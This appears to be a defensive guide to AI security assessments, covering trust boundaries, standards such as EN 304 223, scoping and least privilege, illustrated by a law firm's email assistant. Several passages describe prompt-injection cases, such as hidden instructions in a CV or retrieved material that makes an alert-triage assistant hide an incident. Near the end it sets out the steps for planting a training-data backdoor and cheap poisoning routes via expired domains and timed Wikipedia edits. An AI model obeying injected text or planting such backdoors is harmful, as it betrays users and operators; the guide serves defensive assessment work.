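# Assessing the security of an AI system: how it is developed, hosted and accessed

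## What an AI security assessment examines

In an AI security assessment, a person or team, called the assessor, examines an AI system and judges whether it is secure enough to buy, launch or keep running. The developer creates or adapts the system, and the operator deploys and runs it. One company can be both developer and operator.

NIST, the US standards agency, defines a security control assessment as testing or evaluating a system's safeguards, or "controls", to find out how far they are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". A safeguard can meet the first two conditions and fail the third, as when a chatbot's filter is installed correctly and runs as designed, but attackers still get past it by rewording their requests.

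An AI security assessment examines a whole system, not just a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The system doesn't have to be a chatbot. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, count anything data-driven as the AI component of a larger system, even a simple statistical regression.

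### From training data to a running service

A developer starts by collecting and cleaning data. For a large language model, which processes and produces text, the data include books, articles and vast numbers of web pages. Training software then feeds the examples through a network of numbers, the model weights, which often start random. It measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats the process. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, gives the example of a model learning that "years" is the most likely word after "four score and seven". For the largest models, this first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers build face-recognition models the same way, but with far less data.

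A pre-trained language model is of little use until developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to turn it into a chatbot or a coding assistant. The data might be sample conversations, or model outputs that human reviewers have scored. Initial training costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Rescorla, and fine-tuning an existing model costs comparatively little, so one company often adapts a model that another built.

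Training produces a set of files containing the weights, and anyone who has those files can run the model. Some developers keep them secret and sell access to the model over the internet, while others publish them as an open-weight model that anyone may download. In both cases, someone loads the weights onto a computer, sends in an input and gets an output, a process called inference.

On its own, a model can draw only on its training, which ended on some date and probably did not include the operator's private files. Operators therefore add retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and puts them into the model's input. They can also connect tools, which are programs that read a calendar, send an email or run a command. A system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through such tools is an agent.

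### One request, step by step

Rescorla explains tool use with an agent that books meetings. Give that agent a company policy to consult as well, and a request takes roughly this path:

1. An employee signs in and asks for a meeting with Alice and Bob that complies with the room-booking policy. The application passes the text to an "agent wrapper", the ordinary software around the model.
2. The wrapper searches the company's documents and copies out the relevant part of the policy.
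3. The wrapper sends the model one combined input: the operator's standing instructions, the employee's request, the policy text and a description of each available tool. Often this input travels to another company's servers.
4. The model cannot open a calendar. It produces text in an agreed format that names a tool for checking availability, along with the two people.
5. The wrapper recognises the format, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. It does this without notifying the employee.
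6. The model's next output names the tool that creates invitations, and the wrapper runs that one too.
7. The model produces an ordinary sentence confirming the meeting, and the wrapper displays it.

An assessor looks for the trust boundaries in such a path, the points where data or commands pass between parts that deserve different levels of trust. Even this path has several. Anyone who can edit the policy document can add text to the model's input, and so can an outsider whose invitation is already in Bob's calendar. The wrapper, which is conventional code, carries out every action, so it is a natural place to enforce limits. The possible damage depends on the tools, which range from a web lookup to running any command on the user's computer.

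The path also runs through different organisations. Rescorla lists the model provider, training data sources, customers, and outside data and systems as potentially separate parties. Misbehaviour by any one of them can make the whole system misbehave.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists aim to protect three properties of an AI system: it should work as intended, be available when needed and not reveal sensitive data to unauthorised parties. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) and its partner agencies set out these goals in international guidelines.

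**Confidentiality** means that only authorised people can read the information. An AI system can leak information through its answers alone. Smith and Ingram describe attackers who query a model and use its confidence scores to infer whether a particular record was in the training data. Researchers have also used a face-recognition model to reconstruct recognisable pictures of the people it was trained on.

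**Integrity** means that data and behaviour stay as their owners intended, free of unauthorised influence. Rescorla cites a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle. The researchers who made the turtle had only shaped the object, and nobody had tampered with the classifier or the computer it ran on.

**Availability** means that the system works when people need it. An attacker can exhaust a model's computing capacity with computationally demanding requests, as with any online service. Smith and Ingram add a subtler attack, flooding a detection system with false alarms. The system still runs, but staff can no longer use its alerts, so both integrity and availability fail.

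### What differs from ordinary software

Programmers write the rules of an ordinary program, so a reviewer who finds a fault can usually point to the lines that cause it. A model's behaviour comes from training, and no line in its weights corresponds to a rule such as "never approve an invoice above the limit". Rescorla notes that developers cannot reliably predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, even ones very similar to the training examples, and that many models can respond differently to the same input. One successful test is therefore weak evidence, and an assessor needs to repeat tests and count the failures.

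Language models also receive instructions and data in the same input, which makes them vulnerable to prompt injection. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate, the model may comply. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it (David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*). Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by sending commands and data separately. A language model has no equivalent separation, because all it does is predict the next piece of text from everything before it. David C thinks that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection. A language model may be the wrong technology for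 a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Flaws in AI systems are also repaired differently from those in ordinary software, where a vendor fixes a coding error by changing the faulty lines and sending out an update. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, identifies 31 classes of vulnerability in generative AI. Most come from the way models learn from data, and many can be only partly patched. The remedies are to check where data came from, restrict what the system can do and monitor it, but these may reduce a weakness without removing it. If a supplier reports a prompt-injection flaw as "fixed", it has probably only made one version of the attack harder.

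Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories in the US, judge that conventional cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than the mathematical attacks in academic papers, provided that the attacker can get into the system. For example, an attacker who logs in with a stolen administrator's password doesn't need to know anything about machine learning.

### Developed, hosted, accessed

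The assessor's questions fall into three groups.

- **How was the system developed?** This covers the training data, the original model, later fine-tuning, the surrounding software and the people who made each of them.
- **Where is it hosted?** This covers whose computers run the model and store the data, in which country, and what the people who run those computers can see.
- **Who or what can access it?** This covers the people and programs that can use, change or administer the system, and also the documents and tools that the system itself can reach.

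Buyers' questionnaires already cover much of this. GovRAMP, a US organisation that verifies the security of cloud services for state and local governments, suggests asking whether the supplier built the model in-house, where the model runs and where the customer's data flow. The Australian Government's *Questions to ask AI suppliers* (2026) adds questions about who built the individual components and whether subcontractors receive any data.

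A good answer in one group does not make up for a missing answer in another. GovRAMP points out that a model on an air-gapped machine (one with no connection to outside networks) may still derive from a foreign base model. Similarly, Rescorla notes that running a model locally greatly reduces the risk that the model's provider misuses the data, but that the customer still cannot inspect the weights to find out whether someone trained the model to misbehave.

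The groups are also not stages that an assessor finishes one after another. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) divides an AI system's life into design, development, deployment and operation. In the part of the guide on RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* page, 11 of 15 families of controls appear in all four phases. Access control is one of them, because someone has to decide who may alter the training data long before the system has users.

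An assessor who examined only a model's weights would miss the risks that come from how it is deployed. For example, a charity and a law firm might use the same open-weight model. The charity runs it on an office computer with no network connection to shorten its own press releases, and an editor reads every result, so the worst likely outcome is a bad summary. The law firm connects it to a partner's mailbox, with permission to read everything and send replies, so any stranger can put text into the model's input by sending an email. David C's rule of thumb for such systems is to imagine that the attacker has direct access to the tools. Here, that attacker could read the firm's confidential correspondence and write to clients in the partner's name.

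### Who carries out an assessment, and when

An organisation's own security team can usually see the most, including source code, logs and settings, but it may answer to managers who want the system launched. A buyer's team is freer to reject the system but depends on what the supplier discloses. An outside assessor can in principle have both access and independence, if the contract provides for both.

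That contract needs to define "independent". *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) defines a third party as someone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so a colleague from another department could qualify. The researchers tried their framework on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a housing-allocation tool at a government agency. This shows that the framework can fit quite different systems, but the trial is too small to show that it finds the problems that matter.

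Outside assessors also have interests of their own. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to set priorities for the field, and it ranked protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells such assessments. They disclose this, and RAND asked its reviewers to look for bias, but the ranking is still best read as informed opinion from people close to the assessment business.

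There are three natural times to assess an AI system. Before purchase, the buyer can still decline the system or write conditions into the contract. Before launch, the assessor can test the actual configuration, with its real data and permissions; under the 2023 guidelines, providers should release a system only after a security evaluation. The third time is when the system changes, for example when it gets a new model version, tool or source of documents. In later guidance with agencies from seven other countries, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) calls for initial and ongoing assessments, since both models and testing methods change. Changes are easy to miss when someone else hosts the model, because the provider can alter it whenever it chooses. The Australian Government's questions to suppliers include whether the customer can test changes before they take effect.

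The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* found that 64% of surveyed organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. This included 40% that reviewed their tools periodically and 24% that did so once. About a third had no process. These figures do not measure how thorough the assessments were.

### Penetration tests, safety evaluations and audits

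Suppliers often answer a request for a security assessment with a report on something narrower.

| Activity | Main question | Usual object | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security assessment | Is this system secure enough for this use? | The whole system, including hosting and access | Risks outside the agreed scope; later changes |
| Penetration test | Can skilled testers defeat the defences? | A system or some of its parts | Attacks that the testers lacked the time or skill to try |
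| Model safety evaluation | Does the model show dangerous abilities or behaviour? | A model, often before release | What the model can reach once an operator connects it |
| Compliance audit | Does the organisation meet a written set of requirements? | Controls, procedures and records | Threats that the requirements omit |

A penetration test can form part of an assessment. NIST's *penetration testing* glossary entry describes real attacks on real systems with the tools that actual attackers use. The control text in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* classes the test as a specialised type of assessment, limited by time, resources and skills. With AI, it is also less clear what counts as breaking in. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that sorts security alerts for a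 company. An attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant downgrades a serious incident so that no analyst sees it. The attacker has stolen no password and entered no server, so a test that looks only for unauthorised access would record no failure. Allahbakhsh and colleagues would count this as a penetration because a feasible attack made the system violate its purpose. They would treat a model error that no attacker can bring about as a matter of reliability. Their case rests on a constructed example, not field trials, but the buyer should still check what the testers agreed to treat as success.

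Safety evaluations partly overlap with security assessments. By a common but not universal convention, safety concerns misbehaviour without an attacker and security concerns misbehaviour that someone provokes, though Rescorla notes that the line between them can blur. A developer's safety evaluation might measure whether a model helps with weapons or encourages self-harm. Good results on those tests are weak evidence that the law firm's mailbox is secure, because the harmful act there would be forwarding an ordinary email to the wrong person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes an "evaluation gap", in which tests before deployment do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk.

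According to NIST's guidance on control assessments, excerpted in ComplexDiscovery's *Time to Assess?*, the purpose of an assessment is to verify that controls meet their goals, not to complete checklists or produce paperwork for passing audits. An operator may have perfect records of a quarterly permissions review while the assistant's account can still open every mailbox in the company. A compliance audit can still supply useful evidence, and the law or a contract may require one.

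## Setting the scope, the responsibilities and the criteria

Before testing, the assessor describes the system, works out who is responsible for each safeguard, and agrees with whoever commissioned the assessment on what would count as secure enough. Without these steps, the assessor may test the wrong thing. For example, the supplier's answers may describe last year's version, or the test account may lack permissions that the real one has.

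Suppose that the law firm from the previous section bought its email assistant from a small software company. The company downloaded an open-weight model, fine-tuned it on sample legal letters and now runs it on rented cloud servers. The assistant reads a partner's mail and drafts replies. The partner checks and sends each draft, but the assistant's account also has permission to send mail by itself.

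### Describing the system

The description starts with a list of assets, meaning anything whose theft, corruption or loss would do harm. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European standard EN 304 223, requires developers, operators and the people in charge of data to keep an inventory of their assets and the connections between them. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* groups assets into algorithms, computing resources, data and "human talent". People are easy to forget, but an engineer who can rewrite the assistant's instructions can do as much damage as a software fault.

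The firm's list would include the model files, the sample letters, the standing instructions, the wrapper software, the mailbox, the credential that opens it, the cloud account and everyone who can administer any of these. It should also include the logs. If the software records every input so that engineers can trace faults, the logs contain a second copy of the partner's correspondence, perhaps with weaker protection than the mailbox.

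The inventory should also include abilities that nobody uses. ETSI requires developers to manage the risk from superfluous functions, and gives the example of a model that handles several kinds of input in a system that needs only one. If the firm's model can read images, an attacker might hide instructions in a picture attached to an email. A supplier's AI bill of materials, a structured list of the system's parts, speeds up the inventory, but the assessor still has to compare it with what is running.

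Next, the assessor draws a diagram of how data move between the assets. Users' requests are obvious, but people tend to leave out backups, logs, retraining and support staff's access. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, supply chain guidance that New Zealand's NCSC issued with the Australian Cyber Security Centre and six other agencies, advises organisations to find out which suppliers can access their data, how they use it and whether any of it goes abroad. At the law firm, an email passes from the mailbox through the wrapper to the model, and a draft comes back. A copy also goes into the log, where the software company's engineers may read it. If they use it to fine-tune the next version, one client's secrets could turn up in another firm's draft. Under EN 304 223, operators must tell users how their data will be used, accessed and stored, and an outside developer must give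 operators that information. A supplier that claims to follow the standard therefore has no good reason to withhold it.

The assessor marks the trust boundaries on the finished drawing and asks who can send something across each one and what it could do on the other side. Anyone can email the partner, so the boundary between the mailbox and the model deserves close attention. The risk from the software update channel is less obvious. The firm trusts this channel, but the software company, or anyone who breaks into its systems, can use it to replace the model overnight.

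The drawing also helps the assessor name the likely attackers.

| Attacker | Starting point | Likely aim |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger | Can email the partner | Get client documents, or make the assistant send a false payment request |
| The other side in a lawsuit | Can email the partner, and knows the case | Get particular letters |
| A criminal with a stolen administrator's password | Can log in directly | Copy the mailbox or the logs |
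| A dishonest employee of the software company | Can change the model or its instructions | Sell data, or plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers |
| Someone who plants text on public websites | Hopes that the original developer trains on it | Influence every system built on the model |

Writing down the aims helps the assessor set some threats aside. A thief gains little by stealing a base model that anyone can download. Theft of the weights is a major concern for companies that build the most advanced models, and RAND wrote a separate report to help them update their threat models. ETSI names three AI-specific attacks that a threat analysis should address. In data poisoning, an attacker plants malicious examples in the training data. The other two are the confidentiality attacks from the previous section, model inversion (reconstructing training data)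 and membership inference (detecting whether a particular record was in the training data). These two matter to the law firm if the sample letters came from real clients.

The same steps work for conventional machine learning. NIST (2026) outlines the cases of a system that predicts equipment failures from sensor readings and one that screens job applicants' CVs. Applicants all want a particular output from the screening system and supply part of its input, so they can attack it without breaking into anything. Someone who wants to falsify the sensor readings usually has to get into the equipment or the network first.

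The depth of an assessment depends on how much harm an attack could do and how easily an attacker could reach the system. US federal agencies rate systems as low, moderate or high impact, according to the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The charity's offline summariser would rate low, and an assessor might only confirm where the model came from and that the computer has no network connection. The depth can also vary within one system. At the law firm, the assessor might read the documents about the original model's training, inspect the cloud account's settings, and run attacks on the path from incoming to outgoing email. The eight agencies recommend prioritising the components and suppliers responsible for critical security functions.

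The resulting scope statement records the version, configuration, date and everything the assessment leaves out. Each exclusion needs a reason and the name of the person who accepted it. Otherwise, a manager reading the final report may assume that the assessor found no problem in a part that nobody examined. The statement also goes out of date. ETSI requires developers and operators to revisit their threat analysis whenever they add or change a setting, so adding a single tool can be enough to require a review of the scope.

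### Who is responsible for each safeguard

EN 304 223 divides the people and organisations around an AI system into five groups. Besides developers and operators, it names three others:

- **Data custodians** control who may use the data and protect its integrity. The group also includes those who set the policies for using it.
- **End-users** are the employees and consumers who use the system.
- **Affected entities** do not necessarily use the system. ETSI's definition covers people and technologies that are "not directly affected" by it, which is an odd way to describe them. In practice, the assessor should include people such as the firm's clients, who may suffer from the assistant's mistakes without ever using it.

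These groups can overlap, and each can include more than one organisation. The company that trained the original model and the software company that adapted it are both developers. The software company is also an operator, because ETSI's definition covers businesses that deploy systems for others under contract. The law firm is an operator too, because it connected the assistant to its mail, so an assessor who asks who the operator is could get two different correct answers. The law firm's records manager is the data custodian for the correspondence, and someone at the software company has that role for the sample letters.

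Developers and operators share most duties in the standard. Of its 13 principles, 11 apply primarily to both, and three of those also apply to data custodians. The principle on documenting data, models and prompts applies primarily to developers alone. Principle 10, on communication with users, has no label showing whom it primarily applies to, though its provisions mostly concern operators.

Developers and operators must both make sure that an AI system has only the permissions it needs, but because they share this duty, each can easily leave it to the other. For example, the software company's installer might request permission to read, send and delete mail because some customers want all three. The company's engineers might expect each customer's administrator to refuse whatever is unnecessary, while the law firm's administrator approves the whole request, assuming that the company asked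 only for what the assistant needs. The assistant could then delete the partner's mail, even though each side could truthfully describe a process for limiting permissions. New Zealand's NCSC and its partners warn that work with third parties can create this kind of ambiguity and leave gaps in security.

Other duties in the standard can fail in similar ways:

| Duty | Developer's part | Operator's part | How a gap could open |
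|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Must test a system before release; should share the findings | Must test before deployment, with the developer's support | The developer tested only the model, but the operator thinks that the test covered the mailbox connection |
| Threats without a fix | Must tell operators about them | Must pass the information on to end-users | The developer mentions prompt injection in a technical note that nobody at the firm reads |
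| Model updates | Must provide security updates where possible and notify operators | Must tell end-users before updating a model | The software company changes the model, and each operator expects the other to announce it |
| Logs | Should monitor performance over time | Must log system and user actions; should analyse the logs | The software company stores the logs, the firm assumes that someone is watching them, and nobody reads them |

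With an open-weight model, nobody may be responsible in practice for the developer's duties. The original developer may have published the files without a contract with any of their users, and ETSI acknowledges that some developer provisions are less applicable to open-source models. If a researcher later finds a backdoor in the model, there may be nobody obliged to tell the law firm. Those who build on the model have to make up for this. Under the standard, they must rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use. An operator who chooses a poorly documented model must also justify the choice in writing, assess its risks and add controls to reduce them.

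To find such gaps, the assessor can give each party the same list of duties separately and ask for the job title of whoever performs each one. There is a gap wherever each party names the other. Where both name themselves, the assessor should ask each for the most recent record of the work, since each may be doing only half of it. The contract should then settle any responsibilities that remain unclear. The eight agencies suggest terms that restrict the use of customers' data for training, grant audit rights, set requirements for service continuity and divide responsibilities explicitly. They advise raising these matters early, while the buyer can still choose another supplier.

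### Choosing the criteria

Criteria are the requirements against which the assessor judges the evidence. Published criteria are easier to defend than ones the assessor writes from scratch, and suppliers can prepare for them. Besides EN 304 223 and the eight-agency guidance, there are four widely applicable sets: the AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool by Hodgson and colleagues at RAND; the AI Controls Matrix of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association; SAFE-AI, a framework from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation; and the "overlays" for AI that NIST is developing for SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls.

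| Criteria | What the assessor can ask with them | Whom they bind | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | Does each party perform its basic duties, from design to disposal? | Those who accept it by contract | Numerical thresholds |
| Eight-agency guidance | How does the supplier handle ten kinds of supply chain risk? | Nobody | What a good answer looks like; detailed advice on agents |
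| RAND guide and tool | Which controls should come first? | Nobody | Legal compliance; a final verdict |
| AI Controls Matrix | Does the supplier meet each of a broad set of control objectives? | Suppliers that commit to it | How much each control matters for this particular system |
| SAFE-AI | How does AI change the controls that the organisation already uses? | Nobody | A route for organisations that do not use NIST's process |
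| NIST overlays | How should SP 800-53 controls change for each type of AI? | Nobody so far | Finished overlays of any kind |

### EN 304 223 in detail

EN 304 223 began as a British document. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) was voluntary, and the government submitted it to ETSI as the basis for an international standard. ETSI published a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted the European standard on 8 December 2025. Its 13 principles follow the life of a system:

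- **Design:** train staff about threats; design for security as well as performance; analyse threats and manage risks; make human responsibility possible.
- **Development:** track and protect assets; secure the infrastructure; secure the supply chain; document data, models and prompts; test and evaluate.
- **Deployment:** communicate with end-users and affected entities.
- **Maintenance:** provide updates; monitor the system's behaviour.
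- **End of life:** dispose of data and models securely.

These principles contain 72 numbered provisions. In ETSI's drafting language, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The word "shall" appears in 49 provisions, and the other 23 contain only recommendations. Some of the recommendations may matter a great deal to a buyer. For example, developers and operators "should" use independent security testers, and operators "should" analyse their logs. A supplier could meet every requirement without doing either, so a buyer who wants them has to put them in the contract.

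Only some of the standard's provisions are clear and testable, although Hall, who works for the UK department that wrote the original code, describes the standard as a whole that way in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*. An assessor can easily check whether a company has published a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. But developers and operators must also ensure that systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", and the standard does not specify how skilled the attacker is, how many attempts to allow or how many may succeed. No language model would pass if a single successful prompt injection counted as failure. Where the wording is this open, the assessor has to add a threshold. Some of RAND's baseline controls are more specific, such as keeping records of physical access to computing facilities for 90 days.

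The standard refers readers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating systems against its provisions. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, from the trade association techUK, reported in January 2026 that this document was still in development. An assessor who plans to rely on it should check its current status in ETSI's catalogue. ETSI's standard on internet-connected consumer devices already has a similar document. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI's consumer IoT cybersecurity 'conformance assessments'*, Germany's cybersecurity agency values it because it makes test results comparable, and manufacturers can use such tests to obtain a German security label. Without a common method, two competent assessors can reach different verdicts on the same AI system. If a supplier claims to conform to EN 304 223, the buyer should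 ask who checked, how they did it and which provisions they covered.

EN 304 223 is a European standard, not a law. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards, but that deadline did not apply to companies. The Estonian standards body's entry for *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025) lists no related directive or regulation. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that follow a "harmonised" standard are presumed to meet the corresponding legal duties. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported in December that the first standard to gain that status covers quality management. EN 304 223 offers no such presumption, so suppliers that follow it still have to show that they comply with the Act.

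The standard is not intended for research systems that nobody plans to deploy. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) accompanies the standard and gives examples for developers and operators. In January, ETSI (2026) announced a further report on applying the principles to generative AI, with more prescriptive specifications where necessary.

### The alternatives in detail

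The eight-agency guidance is the easiest to use in a conversation with a supplier because it attaches a "key question" to each of ten risks. Three questions cover the training data's source and quality, malicious tampering with it, and the damage if it were exposed. Four are about the model, including whether someone has altered it or hidden malware in its files. The other three cover the surrounding software, the infrastructure and hardware, and third parties' security practices. The agencies list possible safeguards after the questions and match six of the ten risks to entries in NIST's catalogue of attacks on machine learning.

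The questions are open-ended, though, so a supplier can answer them with generalities. If the assessor asks how the supplier checks models for hidden malware, the answer may be "We use industry-leading scanning tools." The agencies caution that the effectiveness of such tools can be hard to verify. It would be better to ask which tool scanned this file, when, and with what result. The guidance also focuses on what is specific to AI supply chains. The agencies leave ordinary supply chain security to other documents and tell readers to seek specific advice on language models and agents. In the law firm's case, an assessor who asked the ten questions would learn a good deal about the software company but much less about what a malicious email could do.

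RAND's guide is the most useful when time or money is short, because it ranks controls. RAND took lists of threats from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues common software weaknesses, and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, and mapped each control to the threats it mitigates. For example, it lists restricting a model's interface to authorised users as a safeguard against broken authentication, model theft and "excessive agency" (giving a system too much power to act). RAND then ranked the controls by a weighted sum of the threats each one mitigates.

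For example, if a control helps against three threats with invented weights of 3, 2 and 2, its score is their sum, 7. A control that helps against only one threat, with a weight of 5, ranks lower, even if that is the only threat that matters for a particular system. Removing the assistant's permission to send mail might be the best single improvement the law firm could make, yet a general ranking could place it below broader measures. RAND acknowledges that an organisation's risks may differ and offers the order as a starting point. The accompanying tool partly addresses this by tailoring its advice to the user's answers. Hodgson and colleagues do not intend the guide to replace compliance frameworks, legal advice or expert consultation.

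The AI Controls Matrix suits buyers who want to compare several cloud suppliers, because each supplier can answer the same questions about the same control objectives. Its auditing guidelines help an auditor check the answers. Its breadth is useful for comparison but burdensome for a small system, and the assessor has to decide which controls are relevant. SAFE-AI, from MITRE, fits organisations that already follow NIST's risk management process. It provides lists of threats, remaining risks and controls, along with interview questions for an assessment. These save preparation time, but an interview shows only what people believe about a system, not how it behaves.

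NIST's overlays may eventually become the natural choice for US federal agencies, which already have to use the SP 800-53 catalogue. An overlay adjusts the catalogue for a particular technology or setting. NIST plans overlays for five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and the work of AI developers. In practice, the overlays would be optional even for many organisations that use the catalogue, since NIST invites them to adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they find useful.

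None of the overlays is finished, so a supplier cannot truthfully claim to comply with "the NIST overlay for agents". As of its update on 20 October 2026, the project page listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026. NIST had first aimed to publish a draft in early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. It then planned to release drafts of an overview and the predictive AI overlay by the third quarter, which ended in June, but neither was on the page in October. In January, NIST planned to complete the series in 2027, resources permitting, with the volume on agents last.

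The outline still shows how NIST adapts its existing controls to AI. Under the control on least privilege, for example, each person or program should have only the permissions its task needs. For predictive AI, the outline applies this to "users, services, models, and pipelines", so an administrator would have to limit the permissions of the software that retrains a model as well as those of the staff who run it. NIST also assumes that the organisation has already put in place NIST's standard controls for moderate-impact systems, so a small business without them could not use the overlay alone.

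Buyers may see these overlays under two names. On 20 October, NIST renamed the project from "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" (COSAiS) to "Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems" (COSIS), after an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that the order changes the terminology but not which technologies federal law covers. An agency's questionnaire about "SI systems" may therefore concern an ordinary CV-screening tool.

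EN 304 223 is a sensible base for most buyers outside the US government, because its provisions usually specify which party is responsible for each duty. The assessor can add the eight agencies' questions for suppliers and use RAND's ranking to decide what to examine first. The criteria should also cover the buyer's own obligations. For the law firm, these include professional rules on client confidentiality, which are likely to be stricter than a general security standard.

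### From a provision to a pass condition

Provision 5.1.2-6 of EN 304 223 shows how an assessor can turn a general duty into a check. When an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources, its developers and operators must grant it only the permissions that it needs to function, and must assess the risk of those permissions. If the assessor asked "Do you follow the principle of least privilege?", almost any supplier would answer yes. A more useful version for the law firm would be:

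- **Question:** What can the assistant's account do in each system that it connects to, which of its functions needs each permission, and who assessed the risk?
- **Evidence:** A list of permissions exported from the mail system while the assessor watches; the firm's approved list of functions; a dated risk assessment with a named author; and the result of an attempt, using the assistant's account, to open another partner's mailbox.
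- **Pass condition:** Every permission matches an approved function, every permission has a risk assessment that is still current, and the attempt to open the other mailbox fails. One unexplained permission is enough to fail the check.

The phrase about what the system needs to function is the weak point. If the software company describes the function as "managing the partner's mailbox", the assistant needs every permission that the mail system offers. The firm should therefore list the functions before anyone looks at the permissions. Here, the only function is drafting replies for the partner to send.

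The assistant fails that standard. It needs to read incoming mail, but none of its approved functions requires it to send or delete anything. The firm can remove the permissions to send and delete, then repeat the check. If the partner wants the assistant to send automatic acknowledgements, the firm could approve that as a new function, but only after assessing what an attacker could do with it. The software company should not be able to approve new functions, because it could then justify any permission after the fact.

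The firm can also automate part of the check. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* (2026) describes another ETSI specification, TS 104 008, for assessing AI systems continuously. Organisations combine their requirements into one list, link each to a risk, and choose a measurement and a threshold. Software then collects the evidence, on a schedule or after an event such as a model update. For this provision, the measurement could be the number of permissions without an approved function, with a threshold of zero. A script could compare the two lists every night and alert the firm's administrator to any difference. However, it would check only the systems in the inventory. If the software company connected the assistant to the firm's billing database, the script would continue to report zero until somebody added the database.

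## Development: where the data came from

A model learns its behaviour from examples, so anyone who can change the examples can change the behaviour. Training data posed the greatest overall risk of the components that Alhajjar and colleagues examined, because a weakness learned in training can carry over into every system that uses the model. Training data can also cause harm if the model repeats confidential information from the data.

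### Four collections of data

The assessor should ask separately about the pre-training data, the fine-tuning data, the feedback that users give and the documents in the retrieval store. Retrieved documents don't change the weights, but they can affect answers as soon as someone adds them. For each collection, the assessor asks what it contains, who could have altered it, what the developer recorded about sources and dates, and whether any of it is secret or personal. For the law firm's email assistant, the answers might be:

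| Data | Who could alter them | Record to ask for | Secret or personal content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training: mostly web pages | Anyone who can publish or edit a page; the original developer's staff | Sources, with collection dates | Personal details that people posted online |
| Fine-tuning: sample letters | The letters' authors; the software company's staff and contractors | The origin of each letter, and who edited it | Client secrets, if the letters are real |
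| Feedback: lawyers' ratings and corrections of drafts | Every user, at every customer | The account behind each rating, and the model versions that used it | Correspondence in the corrected drafts |
| Retrieval: the firm's policies and model contracts | Staff with editing rights; outsiders, if any of their documents enter automatically | Version history, with authors | Probably |

"Publicly available data" is a poor answer to the question about sources, because it omits the names of the sources and the dates of collection. If a website's owner finds that attackers controlled the site in March, the developer needs to know whether it copied the pages in February or April.

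Feedback is an easily overlooked source of training data. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* warns that someone could corrupt a model by deliberately rewarding wrong answers. A supplier that promises not to train on customers' documents may still train on customers' ratings, so the assessor should ask about both.

### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Some data poisoning simply makes a model worse or more biased. A backdoor is harder to notice, because the model misbehaves only when a trigger appears. An attacker could plant one like this:

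1. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as an odd phrase, and the behaviour that should follow it.
2. The attacker writes documents that link the two.
3. The attacker puts the documents where a developer will collect them, or bribes someone who can edit the dataset.
4. The developer trains the model, which learns this link as it learns any other pattern.
5. The model passes its tests, because none of them contains the trigger.
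6. The attacker sends the trigger to the finished system, or waits for a user to type it by chance.

The third step can be cheap. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) describes two methods in data-security guidance issued with agencies from three other countries. The first exploits datasets that are lists of web addresses. If the owners of some listed sites have let their domains expire, an attacker can buy those domains and replace the content. Enough domains for an effective attack often cost about $1,000, and in one case only $60. The second exploits Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times. By editing pages just before a copy is made, an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia before volunteers corrected the changes.

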